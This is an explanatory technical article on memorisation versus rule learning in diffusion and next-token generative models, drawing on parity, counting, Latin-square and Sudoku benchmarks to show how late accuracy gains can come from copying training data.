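# Memorisation versus rule learning in generative models: when late gains in accuracy come from copying

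## How copying can pass for learning a rule

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a finite collection of examples and then produces items of the same kind, such as images, sentences or molecules. Many collections follow rules. For example, a completed Sudoku grid has each digit once in every row, and a correct sum has the right total after the equals sign. A model trained on such a collection can produce items that follow the rule either by learning the rule, which also lets it produce valid items that are not in the collection, or by memorising its training examples and reproducing them. The difference matters for privacy and copyright, and for anyone who wants a model to produce something new.

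Accuracy alone does not show whether a model has learned a rule or copied its training data. Rule accuracy is the fraction of a model's outputs that satisfy every constraint the training data obey. Every training example satisfies those constraints, so a model that only copies training examples has a rule accuracy of 100%. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained image generators on small binary puzzles. The generators never learned the hardest rules within a million training steps, and the researchers attributed the accuracy at the end of these runs to memorisation alone. A late rise in accuracy can therefore come from increased copying.

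Here, a copy is a generated output that matches a training example, exactly or by a stated similarity threshold. The copy rate is the fraction of outputs that are copies; some papers call it the memorisation ratio or memorisation fraction. A novel-valid output is rule-valid and not a copy. N is the number of training examples.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates examples by removing noise. In training, a program takes an example, adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel or coordinate, and passes the result x and σ to a neural network, the denoiser, which returns an estimate of the clean example. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the clean example, averaged over all N examples, many draws of noise and a range of noise levels. To generate, the program starts from pure noise, moves it a small step towards the denoiser's estimate, lowers the noise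 level and repeats until no noise remains.

Many papers use the score instead of the denoiser. The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, so it points in the direction in which that density increases fastest. For a denoiser D, the score at x equals (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², so learning the score, known as score matching, is the same task as learning to denoise.

Squared error has a known best guess, which is the average of all the clean examples that could have produced x, each weighted by how probably it did. In the training loss the only candidates are the N training examples y₁ to y_N. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, derived the ideal denoiser for a finite dataset in closed form:

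D*(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²) and the weights summing to one.

In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) state that the formula weights all training examples equally at very high noise, and so returns their average. At very low noise, it returns the nearest training example.

For example, if the third digit of a three-digit binary string must equal the first, four strings are valid: 000, 010, 101 and 111. Suppose the training set contains all of these but 111, and the ideal denoiser is given the noisy point (0.9, 0.8, 0.9), which is closest to 111. At σ = 5 it returns about (0.34, 0.33, 0.34), close to the training average. At σ = 0.2 it puts nearly all the weight on 101, the nearest training string, and returns almost exactly 101. It gives 111 no weight at any noise level, although 111 obeys the rule.

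A generation run that follows the denoiser with the lowest training loss down to zero noise ends on a training example. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026 textbook) reports that images generated this way match their nearest training images almost pixel for pixel. Adding parameters does not prevent this copying. In ordinary regression, many functions can fit the training data perfectly, and some also predict new data well. But Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* that in diffusion training, only the denoiser that copies the training data attains the lowest training loss.

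### Next-token models

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. It reads the sequence so far, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the training text.

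The same context often recurs with different continuations. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) gives the example of the prefix "The United", after which a model at convergence should give each next token a probability equal to its share of the continuations in the training corpus. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, shows why by splitting the loss into two terms. One is the entropy of the training data, which does not depend on the model. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the training frequencies and the model's predictions and is zero only when they agree. The loss therefore reaches its lowest possible value only if the predictions equal the training frequencies after every context, with probability zero for every token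 that never followed that context.

A string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive digits, so a model that matches the training frequencies at each digit also copies whole strings. In the three-digit example, two of the three training strings begin with 0, so the model starts with 0 two thirds of the time. After 0 it continues with 0 or 1 equally often, and the last digit is then certain, so 000 and 010 each have probability one third. The remaining third goes to 101, the only training string that starts with 1. Because no training string begins with 11, the model gives probability zero to both 111, which follows the rule, and 110, which breaks it. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) states the general result for a generator that also masks forbidden tokens. If its predictions match the training frequencies at every observed prefix, it reproduces the frequencies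 of the training strings exactly. At the minimum of the training loss, valid strings missing from the training set therefore have probability zero, as invalid strings do.

Real models stop short of these minima. Language models compute probabilities with softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so, as Thrampoulidis notes, finite weights can approach the minimum without reaching it. A diffusion network may also be too small to store the training set. Buchanan and colleagues trained denoisers built from M Gaussian components, and at least half of the outputs became copies once M reached about four fifths of N. Training may also end too early for copying, since the time copying needs grows with the size of the dataset.

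Kaiser and Kollmann examined the effect of an imperfect fit in a toy model with training points spaced around a circle. The ideal denoiser could only return to those points. When they blurred it by a controlled error, the paths of the generation runs became smoother and could end at new points. This explains how a model can produce something new, but not how it could learn a rule. Points between two neighbours on a circle also lie near the circle, but the point halfway between the strings 000 and 101 is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is not a string. A model that produces 111 must either have learned something about the rule or have produced the string by chance.

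### Overfitting, copying, matching and obeying

Discussions of memorisation often conflate four things a model can do: overfit its loss, copy its training examples, match the true distribution and obey the rule. A model can do any one of these without doing all the others.

Overfitting is a growing gap between the training loss and the held-out loss, which is the same objective measured on valid examples the model did not train on. Overfitting can begin before any copies appear. Kaiser and Kollmann compared the two losses in well-performing image generators trained on ImageNet and on the smaller CIFAR datasets. The gap widened with longer training and larger models and was smaller for larger datasets. After enough training, the held-out error rose while the training error kept falling, mostly at intermediate noise levels. The gap did not depend on whether any given output was a verbatim copy.

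In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) proved that overfitting can occur without copying in a simplified model of very wide networks, with N proportional to the number of dimensions d. Training first recovers broad statistics of the data. After a time polynomial in d, the training loss has fallen almost to zero because the network has built a narrow spike around each training example. A typical generation run never comes close enough to an example to enter its spike, so the outputs resemble neither the training set nor the true distribution. Copies appear only after a time that grows faster than any polynomial in d. Until then, these networks can generate only Gaussian output, so the result does not show how far apart overfitting and copying are in an image generator.

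A model can also copy without much overfitting. Buchanan and colleagues describe a denoiser that stores a small part of the training set and ignores the rest. It does as badly on most training examples as on held-out ones, so the gap between its training and held-out losses is small, yet every output is a copy. A model can also be pulled towards its training data while its held-out loss is falling. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 face photographs and fed them identical noise. The outputs of different networks first grew more alike, then drifted apart, each towards its own training set, while the held-out loss was still improving. By the usual criterion, fewer than one output in a thousand was a copy.

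To match the true distribution, a model must produce each kind of item as often as the source of the training data does. For images, researchers commonly estimate this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a reference set; lower is better. FID cannot detect copying. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tracked FID on CIFAR-10 against both the training images and unseen test images. The two values stayed nearly identical even as the model went from generating new images to copying training images, because the training and test sets come from the same source and lie close to each other.

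Buchanan and colleagues show that when the number of training examples, N, grows like exp(d log d), where d is the dimension of the data, the training set covers the space so densely that copying it is the same as sampling from the true distribution. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a proof by Farghly and colleagues that overfitting and good generalisation cannot coexist in diffusion models unless N grows exponentially with d.

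Obeying the rule is a weaker requirement than matching the distribution. In the three-digit example, a model that outputs 111 every time has perfect rule accuracy and copies nothing, but it misses three quarters of the valid strings. Conversely, a generator that puts one wrong digit in every Sudoku grid has zero rule accuracy, even though a similarity score may rate it as close to the true distribution.

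### Taking the copies out of the accuracy

When a rule is checkable, a short calculation separates copies from the rest. Let A be the rule accuracy and M the copy rate. If all the training data are valid, all exact copies are valid too, so the novel-valid fraction of the output is A − M. Non-copies make up 1 − M of the output. The accuracy among non-copies is therefore

(A − M) / (1 − M).

Suppose a rule consists of six independent yes-or-no checks. Random output passes all six with probability 1/64, or about 1.6%. The table shows two imaginary models, one that never learns the rule and one that learns it early. Both later begin to copy.

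| Model and stage | M | A | A − M | Accuracy among non-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule not learned, before copying | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| Rule not learned, after copying starts | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| Rule learned, before copying | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Rule learned, after copying starts | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 95% |

The first model's accuracy rises about 25-fold, entirely because of copying. Its non-copies are valid about as often as random output. In a test of 1,000 outputs, 600 non-copies would include nine or ten valid ones by chance, give or take three, so the rise from 1.6% to 1.7% is within chance variation. The second model has learned the rule, but its late gain from 95% to 97% also comes entirely from copying, because copies, which are always valid, have replaced outputs that were valid 95% of the time.

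Wang and colleagues plot the difference A − M, which measures how much new valid material a model produces. It is a poor measure of whether the model has kept the rule, because for the second model the difference falls from 0.95 to 0.57 while accuracy among non-copies stays the same.

The calculation assumes that the training data contain no errors. If 5% of the copied examples broke the rule, only 38% of the first model's output would be valid copies, and the accuracy among its non-copies would be 5%, not 1.7%. A loose similarity threshold causes the same problem, because a near-copy can differ from its original in a digit that makes it break the rule.

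The calculation also assumes that chance matches are rare. The coincidence baseline is the copy rate that a perfect rule learner would show by chance. If all valid outputs are equally likely, it equals the number of training examples, N, divided by the number of valid outputs. For one of Wang and colleagues' parity puzzles, with 4,096 training examples and about a billion valid outputs, the baseline is one in 262,144. In the three-digit example it is three in four, which is high enough to make the formula misleading. A generator that picks among all eight strings at random is valid half of the time and matches a training string three times in eight, so the formula gives (0.5 − 0.375)/0.625, or 20%, as the accuracy of its non-copies. That figure is correct for the non-copies but far below the 50% rate at which the generator obeys the rule overall.

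Later comparisons also depend on when the two rates rise. The rule-learning time is the training step at which outputs first reliably follow the rule without being copied. The memorisation time is the step at which the copy rate first rises reliably above its baseline. The steps between them form the generalisation window, which Wang and colleagues call the innovation window. They set the thresholds at 90% rule accuracy and a 10% copy rate. The rule-learning time excludes copied outputs because a copy rate above 90% would push rule accuracy past its threshold even if the model had not learned the rule.

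### Free samples and held-out questions

The accounting applies to free samples, where the model isn't asked for a particular item. A model trained on correct sums and asked to write any sum can score 100% by repeating "17 + 25 = 42" from its training set. If it is asked for 18 + 26, which is not in the training set, repeating that line doesn't help. Copying the answer to a different question works only by luck, half the time for yes-or-no questions and rarely for two-digit totals. A late gain on held-out questions therefore cannot come from copying whole examples, provided that neither the questions nor rewordings of them appear in the training set. It can still come from a shortcut that falls short of the full rule.

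In supervised learning, a model assigns a label to a given input and is tested on held-out inputs, so the gap between training and test performance is the natural measure of generalisation. Marion and Wu argue that this gap carries little information about what a generative model produces. A freely generated sample has no correct answer to check it against, so it can only be compared with a whole set of reference items. A copy of a training item compares well with any set from the same source.

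Held-out loss is closer to a test of learning, since it measures how well the model denoises an unseen image or predicts the next token of an unseen string. Marion and Wu note that it can detect memorisation but tracks visual quality poorly. It clearly distinguishes copying from rule learning in the three-digit example, where the exact next-token minimiser scores 100% on rule accuracy but has infinite held-out loss on the valid string 111.

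## Parity puzzles in diffusion models

An experimenter trying to separate rule learning from copying needs a rule that a program can check exactly and a known number of valid outputs, and parity offers both. A group of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of ones, so 0110 is valid but 0111 is not. Changing any single bit makes a valid group invalid, so a model that applies the rule must take every bit into account, which is harder for larger groups.

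Wang, Finn and Liu first reported parity experiments in *When rule learning breaks*, a 2025 workshop paper. Their 2026 paper adds repeated runs and other kinds of rule, and revises some of the earlier timings.

### The benchmark

Each training example is a 6 × 6 image of black and white pixels, or 36 bits. Wang and colleagues divided each image into groups of G pixels and gave every group a random pattern with an even number of black pixels. They trained separate models for eight group sizes, from G = 2 to G = 36.

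Half of all patterns of G bits have even parity. A random image therefore passes all 36/G checks with probability 2^(−36/G), so 2^(36 − 36/G) images are valid. The coincidence baseline is N divided by this number.

| G | Groups per image | Chance accuracy | Valid images | Baseline, N = 4,096 | Baseline, N = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1 in 262,144 | 262,144 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 16.8 million | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 256 |
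| 4 | 9 | 1 in 512 | 134 million | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 2,048 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 1.07 billion | 1 in 262,144 | 1 in 16,384 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 4.3 billion | 1 in 1.0 million | 1 in 65,536 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 8.6 billion | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 131,072 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 17.2 billion | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 in 262,144 |
| 36 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 34.4 billion | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 524,288 |

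Chance accuracy rises with G because larger groups mean fewer checks. At G = 36 the image has to pass only one check, which random output passes half the time. A model that copied 30% of its outputs and guessed the rest would score 65% there without learning anything about parity.

The denoisers were diffusion transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, here one per pixel, and each layer passes information between them in a step called attention. The smallest network had 3 layers and about 2.2 million parameters, the standard one 6 layers and 16.5 million, and the largest 12 layers and 129.5 million. Training lasted 1,000,000 steps with 256 images per step, so at N = 4,096 each image appeared about 62,500 times.

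The researchers generated 2,048 images at intervals, always from the same starting noise. They rounded every pixel to black or white, checked parity and searched the training set for exact matches. In their tuning experiments, they recorded an onset only after rule accuracy had stayed above 0.9, or the copy rate above 0.1, for five checks in a row, and they discarded any rule-learning time that fell after the memorisation time.

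A fixed copy threshold of 0.1 does not work for the easiest puzzle. With G = 2 and N = 65,536, the coincidence baseline is 25%, so a perfect rule learner's copy rate would pass 0.1 at about the moment it learned the rule, and the generalisation window would seem to have zero length. When estimating how memorisation time grows with N, Wang and colleagues therefore added the baseline to the threshold, which raises it to 0.35 for this puzzle. At G = 6 the correction is negligible.

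### When rule learning and copying begin

With G = 3 and N = 4,096, the standard network goes through three stages. Its outputs first settle on legal pixel values. Between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, rule accuracy jumps from chance to nearly 100%, while the copy rate stays at its baseline. Copying begins only near 490,000 steps. By then the model already follows the rule, so copying can add almost nothing to rule accuracy, which dips slightly.

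The time needed to learn the rule increases steeply with group size G, from about 10³ steps at G = 2 to 10⁴ at G = 3 and 10⁵ at G = 4. *When rule learning breaks* had put all three within the first few thousand steps. At G = 6, only some runs learned the rule. At G = 9 and above, no network of any size learned it within a million steps, and the late rise in accuracy came from copying.

The amount of training data has little effect on when the models learn the rule. At G = 2 and G = 3, the accuracy curves for 1,024 and 65,536 examples are indistinguishable. At G = 4 and G = 6, more data delays rule learning slightly.

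For the memorisation time it is the other way round: G hardly matters and N matters a great deal. Copying starts after a similar number of steps whether or not the model has learned the rule. Across 34 measured onsets in the standard network, Wang and colleagues fitted

memorisation time ≈ 35 × N^1.14,

which accounts for 94% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. For N = 4,096, N^1.14 is about 13,100, so the formula puts the start of copying near 460,000 steps, almost halfway through a run. Separate fits for each group size give between about 365,000 and 625,000 steps at this N. That is a narrow range beside the hundredfold spread in rule-learning times between G = 2 and G = 4.

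For N = 65,536, the formula gives about 10.8 million steps, so with sixteen times as much data, copying starts about 24 times later. The 10.8 million figure is an extrapolation, because the runs stopped at one million steps. By the formula, copying starts within a million steps only if N is below about 8,100.

The curves for different dataset sizes nearly coincide when the researchers plot the copy rate against the number of times the network has seen each example. Copying begins after on the order of 10,000 viewings per example. At N = 4,096, the formula corresponds to about 29,000 viewings per example.

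### How the generalisation window closes

At N = 4,096, the memorisation time is about 460 times the rule-learning time at G = 2 but less than five times at G = 4. Wang and colleagues explain the failures on larger groups by extending this trend. If rule learning happens later as G increases but the timing of copying doesn't change, copying eventually comes first and the window disappears. More data should reopen the window by delaying copying.

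The results at G = 6 partly fit that account. Models trained on roughly 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 images learned the rule near 10⁵ steps, while models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images never did. By the formula, copying would start near 95,000 steps for N = 1,024, about when the larger datasets led to rule learning, but near 210,000 steps for N = 2,048.

However, the tenfold delay for each extra bit does not continue to G = 6. At that rate, rule learning would take about 10⁷ steps, a hundred times more than the successful runs needed.

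Whether the network learns the rule can also depend on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Wang and colleagues trained the standard network three times on some of the puzzles, changing only the seed. At G = 4 with large datasets, all three runs learned the rule at nearly the same step. At G = 6 and N = 4,096, two runs learned it near 10⁵ steps, while the third never reached 90% accuracy and began to copy. At G = 6 and N = 65,536, only one of the three runs learned the rule.

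Copying cannot explain the two failures at N = 65,536, because at that size it should not start for another ten million steps. Those models had not learned the rule when training stopped. The same may be true of every run with G ≥ 9, including those in which copying did begin. Training on new random images at every step would help settle this, since there would be nothing to copy. With three runs per setting, the difference between two successes and one is not evidence that extra data hurts. More runs are also needed to test the contrast between small and large datasets at G = 6.

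Larger networks learn the rule sooner, but they also copy sooner, so extra size does not necessarily widen the window between the two. The smallest network hardly copied within a million steps, and the largest still failed at G = 9 and above.

*When rule learning breaks* reported a clear benefit from depth. A 12-layer network was almost perfect at G = 6, and more than half of its outputs were novel-valid, while networks with 3 and 6 layers failed beyond G = 4. In later repeated runs, the 6-layer network learned G = 6 two times out of three, so part of that gap may have been due to chance.

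The explanation for why depth matters also changed. The workshop paper argued that a single attention layer combines pixels in pairs, so a product of many pixels needs several layers. The 2026 paper notes that one layer is enough to express parity for a fixed group size. It suggests instead that depth helps because the network's output must change steeply when a single bit flips, and with more layers, each layer can be less steep. Both explanations are intuitions, and the experiments do not show which is correct.

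The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also affects rule learning. At G = 6, the standard rate of 10⁻⁴ produced the earliest rule learning of the six rates tried, and rates of 10⁻³ and above produced none. Mild weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, had little effect on either onset time.

### Why parity is harder than counting

Wang and colleagues tested whether parity over a large group is hard to learn because the rule ties many pixels together. They trained the standard network on a rule that involves all 36 pixels, called exact-K, which requires exactly K of them to be white. They tried seven values of K from 3 to 18. The models learned every version in roughly 10³ steps, about as fast as parity with groups of two, and the value of K made almost no difference. Memorisation took about as long as it did for parity.

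The K = 3 puzzle is a poor test of novelty because it has only 7,140 valid images, and a training set of 4,096 contains 57% of them. The K = 18 puzzle has about 9.1 billion valid images.

The difference between counting and parity lies in how the pixels combine. Wang and colleagues describe each rule by an energy, a function that is lowest on valid images, so that the score points downhill. One part of the energy pulls each pixel towards a legal value without reference to any other pixel, and the models learn that part quickly. The other part is a penalty for breaking the rule. If black is −1 and white is +1, the two penalties are

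parity: ½ (x₁x₂…x_G − 1)²

counting: ½ (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₆ − c)², with c = 2K − 36.

Every squared pixel equals 1 on a legal image, so the parity penalty multiplies out to 1 − x₁x₂…x_G, which contains the product of all G pixels. The counting penalty contains only a constant, single pixels and products of two pixels. A rule's degree is the number of pixels in its largest product, so parity has degree G, while counting has degree 2 however many pixels it covers. This matches the finding that exact-K takes about as long to learn as parity with G = 2.

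Degree matters because it determines how much a model can gain from learning part of the rule. In an even-parity group of six, any five pixels behave like independent coin tosses. A denoiser that has identified five pixels can fill in the sixth with certainty, but knowing only four doesn't help it predict either of the other two. Under the counting rule, each pixel carries some information about every other. With K = 18, a pixel is white with probability 18/36, which falls to 17/35 if one other pixel is known to be white. This information is weak, but a model can use it to improve its guesses a little at a time.

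The model must also learn which pixels belong together. There are 630 ways to pick two pixels out of 36, 7,140 ways to pick three and 58,905 ways to pick four. These counts grow about 11-fold and then 8-fold, close to the tenfold delays in rule learning. But if the delays grew in proportion to these counts, the model would learn the rule 33 times later for G = 6 than for G = 4, which the successful runs contradict.

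Earlier work supports the general pattern. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compute the parity of k hidden bits among n. On small problems, learning took about n^O(k) steps, with the exponent growing in proportion to k. This is close to a theoretical lower limit for a broad class of algorithms. Accuracy rose abruptly, as it does in the diffusion models, but the network had already been making steady progress that neither the loss nor the accuracy revealed.

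Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, proved that a simple denoiser learns pairwise statistics from a number of examples proportional to the dimension of the data. Learning fourth-order statistics requires at least the cube of the dimension in examples, unless they share a correlated hidden structure with the pairwise statistics, in which case a number proportional to the dimension is again enough.

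This exception may explain a surprising result among the counting rules. In one variant, the number of white pixels in each row of six comes from a list, and one of the lists was 0, 2, 4 or 6. Those are all the possible even counts, so this rule is the parity rule with G = 6, applied to rows. Yet Wang and colleagues report that the models learned all the row-counting variants in far fewer steps than parity.

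The valid images are the same in both puzzles, but their frequencies can differ. If all four counts are equally likely, half of the rows are entirely black or entirely white, compared with one in sixteen in the parity data. Two pixels in the same row then have the same colour 73% of the time instead of 50%. The rule still has degree six, but the training data contain strong pairwise correlations that can help a model learn it. On this reading, a rule's difficulty depends on the degree of the statistics that reveal it in the data, which a list of valid outputs does not determine.

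### Latin squares and Sudoku

Wang and colleagues also tried rules with more than two symbols. A 6 × 6 Latin square contains each of six symbols once in every row and column, and there are 812,851,200 such squares. A 6 × 6 Sudoku grid must also contain each symbol once in every 2 × 3 block, which leaves 28,200,960 grids, or about 3.5% of the Latin squares. With N = 4,096, the coincidence baseline is about 1 in 198,000 for Latin squares and 1 in 6,900 for Sudoku.

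If only the rows have to obey the rule, the standard network reaches near-perfect accuracy within about 1,000 steps. When the columns must obey it too, learning is slower and more gradual. The models produce many novel-valid grids, but their accuracy stays further from 100%, and the researchers had to lower the threshold for rule learning from 90% to 85% to record an onset for every task. In these runs, the models reached high accuracy more dependably on Sudoku than on Latin squares, despite Sudoku's additional constraint, but they also copied the most on Sudoku late in training.

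Wang and colleagues attribute this slowdown to nesting, meaning that every cell belongs to several constraints at once and a change that repairs a row can break a column. Degree does not explain the slowdown, because each row, column and block follows a simple counting rule. The models also got the rows right well before the columns. Wang and colleagues suggest that rows are the more local or easier structure, but rows and columns are interchangeable in a Latin square, so the rule itself does not explain that order.

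Memorisation time depended on how the researchers encoded the symbols. In one version each cell held a single number between −1 and 1, and in the other it held six values, one for each symbol, with only the correct one switched on. With the six-value encoding, most models did not reach the copying threshold during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this encoding places valid grids further apart, so that the pull of each training example has to extend further before it captures nearby outputs. The formula 35 × N^1.14 therefore describes one network and one encoding, and its constants should not carry over to other settings.

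### Earlier tests: matrices and shadows

In two earlier studies, diffusion models learned some of the rules in their training data and missed others. *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* (Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky, 2024) used puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle has three rows of three panels, and every row follows the same rule, for example that the number of objects rises by one from panel to panel. The researchers withheld five of the 40 rules and trained the models on 4,000 examples of each of the other 35. The best diffusion model applied the same rule to all three rows in 70.9% of its outputs.

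The researchers looked for copied puzzles, rows and single panels. One diffusion model generated 800,000 puzzles over the course of training. No complete puzzle or row matched a training example, but about 34% of the single panels did. To check whether that was excessive, the researchers compared the outputs with a second set of puzzles that the model had never seen, and found matching panels about as often. Such a control set directly measures how often outputs match by chance, which is useful when the valid outputs are hard to count. A next-token model trained on the same puzzles copied 14.9% of its rows.

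With only 400 examples per rule, the diffusion models did not learn the rules. Copying starts earlier on smaller datasets, so the generalisation window may have closed before the models could learn them, or there may simply have been too few examples.

The diffusion models rarely produced rules that apply a logical operation to a set of shapes, sizes or colours. Under the XOR rule for shapes, the third panel contains the shapes that appear in exactly one of the first two. Wang, Finn and Liu cite this rule as an example of the difficulty with many-way interactions. It only weakly supports the argument about degree, because for any single shape XOR is a parity rule over three yes-or-no facts, and diffusion models learn parity in groups of three without trouble. The models also struggled with AND and OR, which are not parity rules. To apply any of the three operations, a model must first establish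 which shapes occur anywhere in a panel with up to nine positions, and the extra difficulty may come from that step.

*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule about continuous quantities, using 4,000 synthetic images of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The sun and the shadow are always on opposite sides of the pole, and the pole's height and the sun's position exactly determine the shadow's length. The diffusion model put the sun and the shadow on the same side only once in 2,000 outputs, although about 30% of its outputs lacked a recognisable sun, pole or shadow.

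The model learned the lengths only approximately. The researchers measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the proportion holds exactly. R² rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the data to 0.85 after 400, and was still about 0.85 after 4,000. Larger networks, ten times as many images and a higher resolution did not improve it. Ten outputs came within 1% of the correct proportion, and these differed visibly from the closest training images.

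Han and colleagues trained ten times longer and did not see the late gain that copying would bring. The training images obey the proportion exactly, so widespread copying would have pushed R² towards 1. By the end of training, the model had trained on each image 4,000 times, fewer than the parity models needed before they began to copy. The setups differ too much for a close comparison, but the flat curve is what one would expect if the model had not yet begun to copy.

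Han and colleagues blame the training objective, and they prove that a two-layer network trained on it retains a constant error. The proof assumes a network that processes each patch of the image separately. Such a network cannot adjust one patch to fit another under any objective, so the proof gives little evidence about networks that combine information across the image. Their own derivation also shows that the true score, which the model is trained to match, obeys the rule.

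The shadow rule also shows that low degree does not guarantee precision. The rule has low degree because it only requires one product of two lengths to equal another. But a shadow that is slightly too long stays too long, because there is no step like the rounding that removes small errors from a parity image.

### Has the model learned parity or a table of groups?

A generator could score perfectly on the smaller parity puzzles without computing parity. At G = 6 there are only 32 even patterns, and 4,096 training images contain 24,576 groups, so each pattern appears several hundred times. A generator that stored those 32 patterns and drew one at random for each of the six groups in an image would produce each of the 1.07 billion valid images with equal probability. Its rule accuracy would be 100%, its copy rate would be at the baseline, and almost all of its outputs would be novel-valid.

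The objection holds for group sizes up to 12. At G = 12 there are 2,048 even patterns and 12,288 training groups, so only about five patterns should be unseen. Wang, Finn and Liu acknowledge this in both papers. *When rule learning breaks* states that novelty within a group is impossible in this range and that a model can be original only by combining familiar groups into new images. The 2026 paper calls this "combinatorial creativity" and reports little evidence of novelty at the group level.

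New valid groups are possible only at G = 18, where the training set covers about 6% of the 131,072 even patterns, and at G = 36. At both sizes, the groups that the models had not copied were valid about half the time, as random groups would be, so they gave no evidence that the models had learned parity. But no model learned the rule at these sizes by any measure, so the result does not show what a successful model at G = 3 or G = 4 has learned.

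On the larger puzzles, models probably have more trouble discovering which pixels form a group, and which joint patterns of those pixels never occur, than storing the valid patterns. Larger groups make this discovery harder whether the network ends up with a table or a calculation. According to the workshop paper, models may fail at G = 9 and G = 12 because there are too many valid groups to memorise. But storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a complete table at G = 9 has only 256 patterns of nine bits, and the standard network later reproduces whole 36-bit images from a set of 4,096.

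A complete table permits exactly the same groups as a parity calculation, so no sample of outputs can distinguish the two. The successful runs do show that the model has learned which pixels belong together, which patterns they may form and that the groups vary independently, none of which it would have learned by only copying whole images.

The objection applies only partly to the matrix puzzles, because their rules apply to rows and the diffusion model produced valid rows without copying any. But the model may still have memorised parts of rows. For instance, a rule under which the shape number rises by two allows only three sequences among the seven shapes: 0-2-4, 1-3-5 and 2-4-6. A model could memorise all three and vary everything else. The five withheld rules were a stricter test, and the diffusion models did not produce puzzles that followed any of them in all three rows.

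A direct test for parity would remove a few valid patterns from every training image and count how often the model produces them. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, ran a similar experiment on a small transformer that makes predictions rather than generating images. The data came from a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that all update at once. Each cell's new value was the parity of its own old value and its two neighbours' old values, so there were eight possible input patterns. Gray withheld the answer for one of them by ignoring the model's errors on that pattern during training.

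Flipping any single bit reverses the parity, so the three patterns closest to the missing one all have the opposite answer. Methods that predict from the nearest known cases therefore got the missing entry wrong every time. The transformer recovered it in 8 of 80 runs after 50 passes through the data, and in 47 of 60 runs after 220 passes on patterns that had failed earlier. This shows that a transformer can work out a parity entry whose answer it has never been shown.

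The recovery depended on how Gray trained the model to predict four time steps in succession, with each prediction serving as input to the next. A wrong value for the missing pattern therefore caused errors in later cells that did count towards the loss. Models that predicted only one step never recovered a missing entry, and Gray showed that a single step contains no information about it. Recovery would be even harder for an image generator with withheld groups. No later step would expose its error, and it could lower its training loss by making the missing patterns less probable, because they never occur in the training images.

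## What changes inside the parity models

Wang and colleagues examined the denoiser itself because counts of valid and copied outputs show only when a parity model starts to follow the rule or to copy, not what has changed in the network. They mainly studied the standard network trained on 4,096 images with groups of three pixels (G = 3), which learned the rule by about 30,000 steps and began to copy near 490,000.

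### Comparing the loss on three sets of images

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues measured the denoising loss on three sets of 4,096 images: the training set, valid images that the network was not trained on, and random patterns of black and white pixels, only about one of which would obey the rule by chance. A network that has learned only that pixels are black or white has the same loss on all three sets. A network that has learned the rule has a lower loss on both valid sets than on the random patterns. If it has memorised its training images, its loss is lower on them than on the other valid images.

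The losses separated in that order. The three curves coincided until about 14,000 steps, when the loss on random patterns separated from the other two. The losses on training images and unseen valid images stayed together for hundreds of thousands of steps, then separated around the start of copying.

Both splits came before the corresponding change in the outputs. Wang and colleagues explain that the loss changes as soon as the denoiser does, whereas an output is built up over many denoising steps. They suggest that future work could use the loss instead to date the two transitions. The comparison between training and unseen images doesn't require a rule checker, so it also works for photographs. The comparison with random patterns is harder to transfer because it requires examples that break the rule but otherwise look right.

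A gap between training and held-out loss can open well before the held-out loss starts to rise. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed why, using synthetic sequences for which they could compute the exact denoiser. They split the loss into two parts, the first of which measures how far the network is from the exact denoiser. The second averages to zero on new data, but training can lower it on the training examples. Both parts fell during some of the training, which would explain how their face generators drifted towards the training images while the held-out loss was still falling. When its held-out loss was lowest, the sequence network restored partly noised training sequences more reliably than new ones, which it had not done at an earlier checkpoint.

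### The noise levels that matter

Wang and colleagues measured the losses at 50 noise levels, from σ = 0.002 to σ = 80. The losses separated random patterns from valid images only between about σ = 0.1 and 2, and training images from unseen valid images only between about σ = 0.2 and 2.

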